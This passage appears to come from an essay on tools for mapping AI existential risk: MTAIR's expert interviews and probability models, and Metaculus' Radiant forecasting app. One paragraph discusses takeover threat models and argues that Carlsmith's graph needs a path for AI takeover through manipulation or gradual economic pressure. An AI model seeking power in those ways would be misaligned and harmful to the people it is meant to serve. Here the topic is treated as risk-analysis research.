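The team planned to learn how experts understand key terms before asking them for probabilities, because asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is little use if experts mean different things by it or reject the idea. They adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An expert gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in any way that seems useful, and explains the grouping to an interviewer. Experts can add missing terms or put copies of a card in several groups. Comparing the results would show where two people divide up the subject differently.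 When the team described the method, they had tested it only internally and had not found a clear way to summarise the results.

The team next planned to fill the whole map with experts' estimates, let users replace any they disliked, and run simulations to calculate the chance of each catastrophe. They also wanted to include doubts about the model itself, such as the poor reliability of long-term forecasts. The 2022 report still calls the software an initial implementation that can incorporate probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* says the project gathered estimates through structured expert interviews, but the team's own account describes this as a plan.

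The amount of work required was probably part of the problem. The same thesis chapter estimates that turning one argument into a formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, and says that updating a model meant rebuilding most of it. These are an outsider's estimates, but keeping a map of an entire field current would clearly take a lot of work.

Later work under the MTAIR name was narrower. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents a model, based on Carlsmith's six steps, that users can run with their own numbers. It treats conflicting models as competing experts. It also allows for general scepticism about long abstract arguments. This scepticism may explain why superforecasters stayed doubtful about AI risk even when they agreed with experts on many nearer-term predictions. Workshop participants wanted to give such considerations from outside the model as much weight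 as the model's estimate.

They also objected to part of the graph. Carlsmith's argument passes through a stage in which AI causes about a trillion dollars of damage, which fits a violent takeover but not one by manipulation or gradual economic pressure. The graph needs a separate path for these quieter takeovers, because changing the probabilities would not fix the problem.

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* also describes an encouraging precedent from outside AI. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After they began using a shared model, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on one plan, which California then made law. This is a single success reported by advocates of the method, and the dispute was about existing platforms rather than a future technology. But it shows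 that people can agree on what to do without first agreeing on everything else.

### Radiant

MTAIR started with arguments and planned to add forecasts later. Metaculus' app Radiant starts with forecasts, which appear as nodes, and users draw the relationships between them. According to Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers*, the map can also include events, policies and trends. AI helps users write forecasting questions and suggests connections they may have missed, which could save much of the labour that MTAIR required.

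Metaculus describes Radiant as a prototype. Its early users include Renaissance Philanthropy and a study group at ARIA, a British research funder that has helped to fund the app. Both are mapping obstacles to progress in fields such as bioengineering. Consulting clients have used it for AI job displacement and military disempowerment. Scenario simulation, expected-value calculations and collaboration between several users are planned but not yet available. For now, users can map how forecasts relate but would need another tool to calculate what follows when one of them changes.

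Metaculus says the links in Radiant are causal, but drawing an arrow doesn't establish causation. FutureSearch criticises a forecast by Claude Opus 5 because its key consideration was a correlation, which a decision-maker could easily mistake for a cause. AI forecasters may also be worse at forecasting links than single events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on conditional ones about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, though the experts interviewed still thought they were behind top superforecasters.

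A builder using Radiant should record whether a person or an AI proposed each link, and have a person check the important links by asking whether changing the cause would change the effect. Metaculus reports no accuracy results for Radiant. One useful test would be to give two groups the same short-term conditional questions, show the map to only one group, and compare their scores.
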